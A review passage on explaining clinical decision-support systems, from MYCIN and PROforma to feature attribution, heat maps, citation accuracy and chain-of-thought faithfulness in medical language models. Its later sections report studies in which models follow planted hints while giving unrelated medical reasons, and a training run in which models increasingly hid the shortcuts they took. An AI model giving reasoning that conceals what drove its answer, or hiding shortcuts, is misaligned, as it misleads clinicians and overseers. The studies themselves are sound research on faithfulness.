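Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that a complete trace could still fail to justify the advice. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule if the infection might kill the child, but the trace shows only the age limit, so a doctor relying on it cannot judge how serious the harm would be.

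As well as omitting reasons, MYCIN's rules could hide assumptions. Another rule linked alcoholism to certain causes of bacterial meningitis, but applied only to patients over 17. The age condition looked like a medical criterion but had nothing to do with bacteria. It stopped MYCIN from asking about alcohol when the patient was young, on the assumption that nobody aged 17 or under is an alcoholic.

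MYCIN also could not explain its strategy. It established that a patient had an infection, then that the infection was meningitis, and then that bacteria were causing it. The people who wrote the rules had produced this sensible sequence by ordering the conditions within each rule, but the program contained no explicit plan. Elsewhere the order of its questions had no medical meaning, because MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. A student would have found no medical reason for it to ask about crowded housing before burns.

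Clancey found that the number given for a causal rule's strength generally mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of covering it in treatment. A doctor could therefore mistake a judgement about harms and benefits for a statement about how common a condition was.

Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a reworked version of MYCIN that stored strategy and medical facts separately. One of its general rules was to consider common causes of a disease before unusual ones, and a separate classification listed which causes were unusual. Untangling the old rules took many hours with the people who wrote them, and doctors often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later described explanations for rules as reasons reconstructed after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not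 prove it correct.

### Keeping the principles behind the program

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout traced the difficulty of justifying a program's advice to the way people write software. A programmer needs the medical reasons while writing the code, but the finished code runs without them, so translating it into English cannot recover them. The programmer can type an explanation beside each step, but then has to remember to change it whenever the step changes.

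XPLAIN (Swartout, 1983) used an "automatic programmer" to write the advisory program. This software broke an abstract goal into smaller steps, using a domain model of medical facts and domain principles that prescribed what to do about them. XPLAIN recorded how each step was derived and used that record to justify the finished program.

XPLAIN's domain model might state that low potassium and too much digitalis, a heart drug, can each cause dangerous heart rhythms. One of its principles might be to reduce a drug's dose when the patient already has a condition that adds to the drug's danger. From these, the automatic programmer could produce the instruction "if potassium is low, reduce the dose". A trace like MYCIN's would show only the instruction, whereas XPLAIN could also show the facts and the principle behind it.

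Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild large parts of an existing program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, and judged the new explanations better. The approach cannot justify the principles it relies on, so a doctor who doubts one still needs to see the evidence for it.

### Arguments for and against each option

MYCIN and XPLAIN could explain how they reached an answer, but a doctor choosing a treatment also wants to know what counts against it and why the alternatives did worse. Fox and Krause (1992), in *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, made this comparison the basis of the reasoning. They thought that methods based on probabilities and utilities often demanded numbers nobody had. Textbooks may say only that a symptom is "common", and collecting the full statistics can take years. Their method has four main steps:

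1. Propose the candidates, which are the possible diagnoses or treatments.
2. Construct arguments for and against each one, and store the grounds of every argument, meaning the facts and medical theory it relies on.
3. Aggregate the arguments to rank the candidates.
4. Commit to a candidate if the arguments meet a stated condition, and otherwise look for more information.

A program that stores the grounds for its arguments can perform truth maintenance, withdrawing an argument when one of its facts changes. It can also require more than a top ranking before it commits to an option. Fox and Krause suggest, for example, that a program might accept the leading diagnosis only if no missing result could change the ranking. It might also leave a choice open when the choice makes no difference, as with two kinds of ulcer that respond to the same drugs.

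The simplest way to aggregate arguments is to count them, giving each the same weight. Fox and Krause cite a comparison on patients with five stomach and bowel conditions, in which rules without numerical weights were about as accurate as a system that calculated probabilities, at around 70%. In a gynaecology study, the two approaches differed only on rare diagnoses. However, some arguments should outweigh any number of others, so in *Towards a general model for argumentation services*, Fox, Black and colleagues allow an argument to confirm or exclude a candidate outright, as well as to support or oppose it.

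### A treatment decision in PROforma

PROforma is a language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can run. It divides a guideline into four kinds of task: enquiries, which obtain information; decisions; actions, such as giving an injection; and plans, which group other tasks (Fox, Johns and colleagues, *PROforma*, 1996). Every decision has the same five parts. The table shows them for an imagined 48-year-old man with high blood pressure, whose doctor is choosing between ramipril and losartan.

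| Part of the decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Ramipril; losartan |
| Arguments | For ramipril: the guideline recommends it at his age. For losartan: the guideline recommends it at his age. Against ramipril: he developed a persistent cough when he took it before. |
| Commitment rule | Recommend the candidate with the highest total, unless an argument excludes it |
| Sources | The patient's record and the laboratory |
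| Mandatory information | Potassium and kidney function |

If each supporting argument counts as +1 and each opposing argument as −1, ramipril scores 0 and losartan scores 1. The program recommends losartan once it has the potassium and kidney results. If the doctor discovers that ramipril had made the man's face swell, she can change the argument against it from "opposing" to "excluding", which rules the drug out however many arguments support it. If she learns that the cough came from a chest infection, she can delete the argument against ramipril. Both drugs then score 1, and she chooses between them.

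If someone enters "protects the kidneys" and "slows the loss of kidney function" as separate arguments, the system counts one benefit twice. The total therefore depends partly on how the authors divided up their reasons. A doctor can notice the repetition if she opens the list of arguments, but not if she sees only the ranking.

The stored arguments can also show what the advice assumes. *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool for teams treating colon cancer that finds arguments with missing data and explains how each could affect the decision. A doctor can then see which missing results matter, which a list of empty fields would not show.

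### The PROforma trials

Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006), in *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, reviewed trials of systems built with PROforma or its ideas. These included:

| System and purpose | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAPSULE, prescribing by family doctors | Trial on common conditions | Accuracy of decisions improved by about 30% |
| LISA, drug doses for children with leukaemia | 36 clinicians, past cases | Deviations from the treatment protocol fell from 37% to 0 |
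| RAGs, genetic risk of breast and ovarian cancer | Family doctors, simulated cases | More accurate family trees, risk assessments and decisions |
| CADMIUM, reading mammograms | Radiographers with and without the system | Fewer missed cancers and fewer false positives |
| Retrogram, choosing HIV drugs | Trial at several centres | More patients reached the target level of virus |
| TADS, assessing suspected breast cancer | 24 clinicians, paper cases, each working with and without the system | Potentially critical errors fell from 16 to 1 |

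All eight trials with quantitative results favoured the software. Fox and colleagues calculate that the probability of this would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, if each result were equally likely to go either way. The calculation doesn't account for disappointing trials that may have gone unreported, and the reviewers had developed PROforma. Much of the evidence came from past or invented cases. The HIV trial is more persuasive because it measured virus in patients' blood, though the review gives no figures for it.

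The trials also do not show how much the arguments contributed. LISA's users might have followed the protocol just as closely if the screen had shown only the correct dose. The RAGs trial came closest to testing the display. Doctors compared RAGs with other software and with pencil and paper, and chose it 91.7% of the time. This shows they liked RAGs, but not that reading the arguments improved their decisions.

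### Critical questions

A list of arguments can look complete because nobody thought of an objection. Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentation Schemes for Clinical Decision Support*, address this with an argument scheme, a template that comes with a standard set of questions. Their main scheme says that if a treatment promotes the goal for a patient with given characteristics, the doctor should consider it. Four critical questions then challenge the proposal:

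- Has the patient already tried this treatment without success?
- Has it caused the patient side effects?
- Does anything about the patient rule it out?
- Are there other ways to achieve the same goal?

An objection can itself be challenged. Suppose the program proposes ramipril for the same man, and the question about side effects produces the objection that it gave him a cough. The next question is whether ramipril really caused the cough, and his record shows that he had a chest infection. This defeats the objection, so ramipril becomes acceptable again. In general, the program accepts a set of arguments if they do not conflict with each other and can counter every attack on them. If the program simply counted arguments, two supporting arguments would outweigh the cough, but under this rule the objection stands until another argument defeats it.

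The resulting map also contains the rejected treatments and the objection that defeated each. If several acceptable sets remain, the clinician chooses among them. Sassoon and colleagues checked the method on case studies of high blood pressure, and one family doctor reviewed the results. The same doctor had supplied the knowledge for the schemes, so the check shows that the schemes captured that doctor's reasoning but doesn't show whether other doctors would agree.

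A question produces an objection only if the program finds information to support one. If nobody has asked the patient which drugs he took before, the program raises no objection to ramipril, just as if he had taken it for years without trouble.

### Evidence that is absent and evidence nobody looked for

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) presents an explanation engine whose input comes from a program that compares patients with a knowledge graph (a network of linked medical facts) for dengue, malaria and influenza. For each finding, the engine separately records whether anyone measured it, how completely the data represent it, and how strongly it matches the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1.

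In one patient's dengue record, the blood had become more concentrated, which can happen in dengue, and this finding scored 1. A low white cell count would also have suggested dengue, but it scored 0 because someone had looked for it and not found it. Nobody had tested for NS1, a protein of the dengue virus, so the engine marked that evidence as unobserved. The engine can recommend a test only when the evidence is unobserved and a written policy lists the test for that disease. The recommendation includes a record of its premises, the rule and the reason.

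Das and colleagues tested whether the distinctions affected the advice by making the engine treat unmatched or incomplete findings as missing. They used 30 patients, each assessed for the three diseases, and the recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 assessments. In ten of these, the engine recommended rest and fluids instead of urgent review, because it treated incomplete data on blood concentration as missing and no longer detected a warning sign.

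The study's 100% figures measure structural consistency. Across records from 11,289 patients, every score lay in its permitted range, every source reference led to a file, all 203,202 number comparisons matched, and every report contained text. A report could pass all these checks and still cite a file that contains a false medical claim.

Labels for observed and missing evidence agreed in 99.29% of about 1.7 million entries. In the other 12,117, a finding was labelled observed in one part of the data and missing in another. The engine uses the "observed" label, so these conflicts could not by themselves trigger a test, but other software that read the "missing" label could repeat the confusion the engine was meant to prevent. Clinicians reviewed only the policy on recommendations. The study did not test whether the diagnoses were right, whether doctors made better decisions or whether patients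 benefited.

### The cost of written knowledge

The main objection to all these systems is that people have to write and update the knowledge in them. Sassoon and colleagues found it time-consuming to draw out the reasoning of a single family doctor. The engine built by Das and colleagues has only seven entries linking missing evidence to a confirmatory test, and they cover just three infections. Fox and colleagues counted about 65 decision points in breast cancer care alone, and a new guideline could change the arguments at any of them.

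One reply is that much of the work is reusable. The four critical questions apply to any drug, and Sassoon and colleagues point out that guidelines already structure much of the medical content. A formal language also allows software to check a guideline for gaps and contradictions. Fox adds in *The CREDO stack* that clinicians can write and test PROforma knowledge themselves, and reports its routine use by family doctors in New Zealand and in a British symptom checker.

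Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, blame maintenance problems partly on developers' failure to record the knowledge behind a design. On this view, writing down the reason for a rule saves work later because the next person to edit the rule does not have to guess the reason, whereas those who reworked MYCIN's rules often did.

The drawbacks can also be worth accepting. If each patient's care involved 65 independent decisions, and clinicians had a 1% chance of error in each, only about half of patients would receive error-free care.

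These replies are stronger for building a system than for maintaining it. Even with a reusable question about side effects, someone still has to enter the fact that ramipril can cause a cough, and notice when the guideline changes. Written knowledge is therefore easiest to defend where the decisions are few, important and governed by an agreed protocol, as with LISA's leukaemia doses. It is much harder to sustain across all of diagnosis, where the missing rule may concern something nobody expected. Clancey recalls an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught the disease by travelling to an inland valley, but that year unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. A program that relied on travel history could have missed the disease even while showing every step of its reasoning.

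## Can explanations of learned models be trusted?

People do not have to write medical rules for a learned model, but that leaves no written rules to show a doctor who asks for a reason. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes two ways to address this. Developers can apply a separate method after training to approximate the model's reasoning, or they can restrict the model to a form that people can read. Language models can also write out reasons and cite sources. All these explanations can sound medically sensible, which makes errors hard to notice.

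### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It usually takes an additive form:

f(x) = base value + sum of contributions

Here x is the patient's data and f(x) is the model's prediction. The base value is the prediction for a reference patient, or the average prediction for a reference group. Each contribution is the number of points by which one input moves the prediction away from the base value.

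Suppose a hospital predicts a patient's risk of deteriorating within a day with this invented formula:

risk (%) = 0.2 × age + 3 × lactate + breathing rate − 24

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. An 80-year-old man has a lactate of 3 mmol/L and takes 26 breaths a minute, so his predicted risk is 16 + 9 + 26 − 24, or 27%. The table explains this prediction by comparing him with two reference patients.

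| | Average ward patient | Average intensive care patient with a severe infection |
|---|---|---|
| Age, lactate, breathing rate | 60, 1, 16 | 65, 4, 24 |
| Base value | 7% | 25% |
| Contribution of age | +4 | +3 |
| Contribution of lactate | +6 | −3 |
| Contribution of breathing rate | +10 | +2 |
| Predicted risk | 27% | 27% |

Both columns are correct. His lactate raises his risk compared with the ward patient and lowers it compared with the intensive care patient. The choice of baseline is an assumption about whom the doctor wants to compare him with, and a bar marked "lactate" on the screen doesn't show which baseline was used. Some baselines make no medical sense. Setting every input to zero, for example, would describe a newborn who is not breathing and give a base risk of −24%.

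The formula above treats each input separately, which most complex models do not. Suppose another model adds 12 points only when lactate and breathing rate are both high. If the software raises the reference patient's lactate first, the prediction doesn't change, so the software assigns all 12 points to breathing rate. In the opposite order, it assigns them all to lactate. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, averages over all possible orders and gives each input 6 points. A doctor might conclude that a normal breathing rate would lower the prediction by 6 points, when it would lower it by 12.

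LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. The explanation therefore depends on how the software alters the data. If it changes each value separately, some copies will describe patients who could not exist, such as a man with a positive pregnancy test.

Contributions describe the model, but doctors can easily mistake them for facts about the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly read the model's correlations as causes. A sedative would slow the man's breathing and lower his score, but it could make him worse.

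Attribution is most useful for spotting an input that counts in the wrong direction. For example, if it had been displayed with the pneumonia model's predictions, it would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could have objected. Attribution works less well when several inputs carry the same information. If the record contains both a diagnosis of asthma and a prescription for an inhaler, the method may split the effect between them, so that neither stands out.

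### Image heat maps

When the input is an image, a list of contributions from a million pixels would be useless, so software colours the image instead, with the most influential areas brightest. Some methods calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Others, called class activation maps, take the patterns that a late layer of a neural network has detected, weight them by their importance for the diagnosis and project them back onto the image.

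A heat map shows only the location of whatever raised a model's score. If a model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia and the map is brightest over the lower left lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch, which a radiologist would also take as a sign of pneumonia. But the same area includes the edge of the heart and perhaps a monitoring wire, and its grain and brightness depend partly on the X-ray machine. The map could look the same whichever of these had raised the score, so the radiologist has to infer the reason and will naturally think of a medical one.

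*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) gives an example from outside medicine. For a photograph of a husky, the map of the image regions that support the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer is right.

Some saliency maps do not even show correctly which parts of an image a model used. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what image models had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers. Several kinds of map changed greatly, as they should, but others hardly changed, so they must have depended mostly on the image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability, inconsistency between methods and limited fidelity to the model among the problems.

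Heat maps can still reveal a serious fault. If the brightest area is a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, the model has probably learned something about the hospital instead of the lungs. A developer who looks through hundreds of maps has a good chance of finding such a pattern, but a radiologist learns little from a single map that highlights a lung.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that people making important decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched the black box for every patient, it could replace the black box. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients. One that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a doctor does not know which patients those are.

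A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. Such a model may be a short list of rules, a table of points that a nurse can add up, or a set of curves like those in the later pneumonia model. The invented risk formula above is also readable. A doctor can see from it that each extra unit of lactate adds 3 points for every patient, so she needs no baseline.

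Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Many models may fit such data almost equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be readable. Developers who can read a model notice errors in its data sooner, and correcting those errors can make the model more accurate.

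The pneumonia research supports both sides. The neural networks of the 1990s clearly outperformed logistic regression, but the later model made of readable curves did slightly better than several less readable methods. The apparent loss in performance from using a readable model therefore came partly from choosing logistic regression, which forces each input to have a straight-line effect.

The case is harder to make for images and genetic data. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that developers may use black boxes because these seem to perform better on data with very many inputs. A single pixel has no fixed medical meaning, so a table of points for pixels would be useless. Rudin and her colleagues have worked on a compromise for mammograms, a model that compares parts of a new image with stored examples. A radiologist can look at the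 examples and judge whether the comparison makes sense, but a neural network calculates the similarity in a way the radiologist cannot read.

A readable model could lead to better care even if it is somewhat less accurate than a black box. Suppose a black box is wrong for 10 patients in 100 and doctors catch one of the errors, while a readable model is wrong for 12 and doctors catch six. If doctors never reject correct advice, uncaught errors affect nine patients with the black box and six with the readable model. London's warning that less accurate models could lead to more deaths holds only if readability does not help doctors catch enough extra errors to make up the difference. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether it does.

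Hospitals can also make only part of a system readable. The cognitive test with about 2,000 hidden features passes its results to written rules, which specialists can review and dispute in a way they cannot with individual hidden features. In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, five neurologists rated nine parts of the pathways set out in these rules and did not find two of them appropriate. One of the two was a preliminary pathway for referring patients for new Alzheimer's drugs.

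A readable model can still rest on wrong assumptions. For example, a doctor would not learn from a simple formula's coefficients that its developers had used medical costs as a measure of need.

### Sources cited by language models

A clinician who wants to check a language model's answer can look at the sources it cites. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists. A real study in adults may support a claim about a drug dose and still be the wrong source when the patient is a child.

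Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, concentrated on the second question. Their program, SourceCheckup, put 800 medical questions to seven language models and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. An earlier version of the study, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, explains the procedure:

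1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page.
2. The model under test answers and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. A sentence that gives the rate of a complication in men and in women becomes two statements.
4. The software downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every source.
5. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it, and an answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements do.

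In the earlier version, GPT-4's verdicts on 284 pairs agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time. This agreement is high enough to compare models, but the verdict on any one statement could easily be wrong.

In the published study, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, depending on the model. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. An unsupported statement can still be true, but a doctor cannot confirm it from the citation, and the citation's presence may make her less likely to look elsewhere.

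Newer models still have this problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three of them on unsolved research questions in biomedicine. When a citation led to a real source, an AI judge found that the source supported the claim 4.1% of the time for GLM-5.1, 29.8% for Qwen3.6 and 41.2% for DeepSeek-V4. These figures are probably too low, because the judge read only titles and abstracts and could have missed support in the full text. The questions were also much harder than most that a doctor would ask.

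A doctor can check a claim faster if the model quotes the relevant sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 questions. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for small formatting differences, and another language model judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. The table shows five of the models.

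| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models almost never invented a quotation. More often they quoted too little, so the quotation supported only part of a claim. For example, a model might write that a drug is suitable for adults over 40 with diabetes but quote a sentence that mentions diabetes and not age. The last column shows that the missing support was usually in the same guideline sections. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching those sections again, which suggests that a hospital could add a similar step to its own software. *Improving Reliability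 and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* takes a related approach, checking the individual facts in an answer against retrieved texts.

Even a perfect quotation does not establish faithfulness, because the model may have found it after settling on the claim. This often does not matter, since a doctor who can read the guideline's recommendation has a good reason to follow it, however the model reached its answer. It matters more when the answer involves judgement, such as which of two guidelines applies to a patient with both kidney disease and heart failure. The quotation can then be accurate without showing why the model chose that guideline.

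### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models also write out their reasoning step by step (a "chain of thought") before they answer. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)* proposes adding this to the antibiotic assistant to show its clinical reasoning. One clinician in the study said the existing links to guidelines "helped me trust the answer", and written reasoning might well have the same effect. Whether that trust would be justified depends on whether the written reasoning describes how the model produced its answer.

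Researchers cannot directly read a commercial model's true reason for an answer, so they change the question and check whether the answer and the stated reasoning change together. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Before any changes, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly.

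In one experiment, Afolabi and colleagues took each step of the written reasoning and blanked out the matching information in the question. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, so they conclude that the answers often did not depend on the stated reasons. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. As with Decision2Care, deleting one clue may not change the answer even if the model used it.

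Another experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers added a sentence such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong. The models chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases, so the hint had changed most of their answers. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. The software that searched for mentions could have missed subtle ones, and Claude's answers had a length limit. Still, most of the ChatGPT and Gemini explanations gave medical reasons for an answer that the model had taken from the hint.

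Doctors often include their own suspicion or a colleague's opinion in what they type, rather than a cue such as "the correct answer is B". *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses cues of this more realistic kind, including a patient's belief and a local practice. Its scoring distinguishes a model that follows the cue from one that mentions it only to check an answer already reached on clinical grounds. As the title indicates, training a model to reason more efficiently does not always make its reasoning less faithful.

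Some researchers think that tests with hints are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It tested small models on general questions, so its results may not carry over to large models in medicine, but the distinction between an incomplete explanation and a false one is useful. If a hint makes a model focus more on the kidneys, and it then finds real evidence of kidney disease, the reasoning may accurately describe how it got from the evidence to the diagnosis. A doctor still needs to know about the hint, because the model might have found equally good evidence for another disease if someone had suggested that one.

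Training can make omissions in a model's written reasoning more common. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that also scored the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

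Doctors can run a simple version of the hint test themselves by asking the question again in a new conversation, leaving out their own suspicion, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Bao and colleagues ran a similar check on Decision2Care by deleting test results. Neither check relies on the model's explanation of its answer.

### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve three common goals for individual patients: winning clinicians' trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias. Both a model and the method that explains it can be wrong. A doctor given an explanation with a prediction has to decide whether to believe the explanation, usually without knowing how often such explanations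 are right. She can judge whether it seems plausible, but this mostly tests whether the model appears to agree with her.

They recommend thorough validation at the hospital where developers built the model and elsewhere, and they oppose requiring explanations for clinical use. They do think explanations can help find faults across many cases. Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call what doctors gain from explanations of black boxes "ersatz understanding", because doctors understand only a simpler substitute for the model that makes the decision.

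Rudin shares this view of after-the-fact explanations, but she concludes that hospitals should use readable models wherever they can. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is much weaker against readable models, because their explanation cannot differ from the calculation. A readable model still needs validation, because a formula can be easy to read and still be wrong.

Another reply is that validation measures performance across a group, while the doctor is treating one patient. Suppose someone types the man's lactate as 13 instead of 1.3. The invented formula would then put his risk at 57% rather than 22%, and no validation study could reveal the mistake. A display of contributions would draw the doctor's attention to lactate at once. A plain list of the inputs would also show the error, without any explanation method, but she might overlook it if the model had 80 inputs.

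Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability do not accommodate patients' interests. For instance, a SHAP chart would not show a patient whether her doctor had checked the software's advice.

Ghassemi and colleagues criticise current methods, so their conclusion could change if better ones appeared. Researchers can measure how often explanations are unfaithful, as the experiments with random weights and misleading hints show. If a method passed such tests on a particular model and on patients like the one in question, a doctor would have some grounds for relying on it. Existing results do not justify relying on heat maps or written reasoning in general.

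For now, explanations give doctors better grounds for doubting a system's advice than for trusting it. If a heat map is brightest over a hospital label, or the written reasoning mentions a test the patient never had, the doctor has good reason to distrust the advice. Even when the map is brightest over the lung, or the reasoning sounds like a good textbook, she has to rely on validation and her own examination of the patient.

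## What do clinicians ask to see, and does it improve their decisions?

Clinicians have asked for decades to see the reasons behind a system's advice, but seeing them does not reliably lead to better decisions. Two recent papers report experiments with language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists made the most correct diagnoses when they could read a model's step-by-step reasoning, but these radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who saw little or no reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one.

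### What clinicians ask for

In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed doctors about computer programs that give advice on patients. The doctors rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of such a program. Most of these programs had not yet left the universities, so few of the doctors could have used one in their own work, and their answers were largely predictions about what they would want.

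Later researchers could show clinicians a working system. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the software's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do well, and its "point of view", such as how strictly it graded borderline cancers. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021), by some of the same researchers, reports that the introductory materials they wrote for a medical AI assistant affected how pathologists used it.

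Interviews about a British asthma system show what can happen when recommendations come without reasons. The system recommended treatment based on the patient's symptoms, recent attacks and a breath test for inflamed airways. *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (Morton, Santillo and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 interviews, mostly with nurses. In 16, clinicians commented aloud as they tried the system or its training module. The other seven took place after clinicians had used the system with patients.

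The developers had kept the recommendations short, listing what to do but not why. One nurse saw advice to look for other causes of a patient's symptoms and dismissed it as generic. She thought the software had ignored the breath test, but it had used the result. Another clinician overrode advice to increase a patient's medication because the patient felt well, and concluded that the test was probably wrong. The team then added a reason to each recommendation. In a case like the second one, the new text said that although the patient's symptoms seemed well controlled, the test still showed inflammation.

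This change addressed the misunderstandings, but the researchers did not measure whether clinicians then chose better treatments. Some objections were unrelated to missing explanations. One nurse kept her patients on their current medication because of the pandemic and uncertainty about the coming flu season, neither of which the software accounted for. Another, with about 20 years of experience, thought the system would be more useful to beginners.

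Clinicians and developers can have different ideas about what information is useful. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use a system's output and what to do next, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the difference suggests why a developer might publish a detailed technical document that clinicians find little use for.

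Clinicians also have concerns that no explanation of a single case could settle. *Enhancing trust in clinical decision support systems* (Jones, Thornton and Wyatt, 2021) discusses a survey of 19 senior British physicians. Each concern received a score based on how serious it was and how often the physicians raised it, with a maximum of 19.

| Concern | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' legal liability is unclear if they rely on the advice | 17.5 |
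| The advice may not be accurate enough to help patients | 15.5 |
| Users cannot see how a "black box" reached its conclusions | 15 |
| It is unclear how thoroughly anyone has tested the system's effectiveness | 15 |
| The system may not use the latest evidence | 14.5 |
| Doctors may follow wrong advice when they would have been right alone | 13.5 |

These physicians had serious concerns about opaque reasoning, liability and the quality of the evidence. A heat map or a list of contributions would not help with the last two. Naming sources is a simpler way to address doubts about evidence. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* describes Swiss antibiotic software that links to the hospital's own guidelines, which most users already knew from a booklet.

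Patients may want different explanations than doctors do. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result.

### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

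Giving clinicians what they ask for may increase their trust in a system without improving their decisions. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate the system. They also measure agreement, which is how often a clinician's final decision matches the system's advice, and accuracy, which is how often that decision is correct. An explanation can raise trust and agreement while leaving accuracy unchanged or reducing it.

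Suppose a doctor would correctly diagnose 70 of 100 patients on her own. The table shows what happens if she uses one of two systems. The rows for disagreements count only cases where either she or the system is right.

| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system gets right | 80 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, system right | 20 | 10 |
| Doctor right, system wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Her correct diagnoses if she follows it in 50% of these disagreements | 75 | 65 |
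| Her correct diagnoses if she follows it in 80% of them | 78 | 62 |

If an explanation only makes her follow the system more often, in 80% of these disagreements instead of 50%, she gets three more diagnoses right with the better system and three fewer right with the worse one. She is no better at telling right advice from wrong in either case. An experiment with a good system could therefore find that explanations improve accuracy even if they only make doctors more likely to follow its advice.

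Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) found a similar pattern in a very small study, *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*. They asked clinicians to diagnose invented patients with balance disorders, using a mock system that was wrong in half the cases. Four participants saw a full list of the facts behind each suggestion, including the patient's history and symptoms, while three saw only the examination results.

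| | Full explanation | Shorter explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Participants whose trust increased | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

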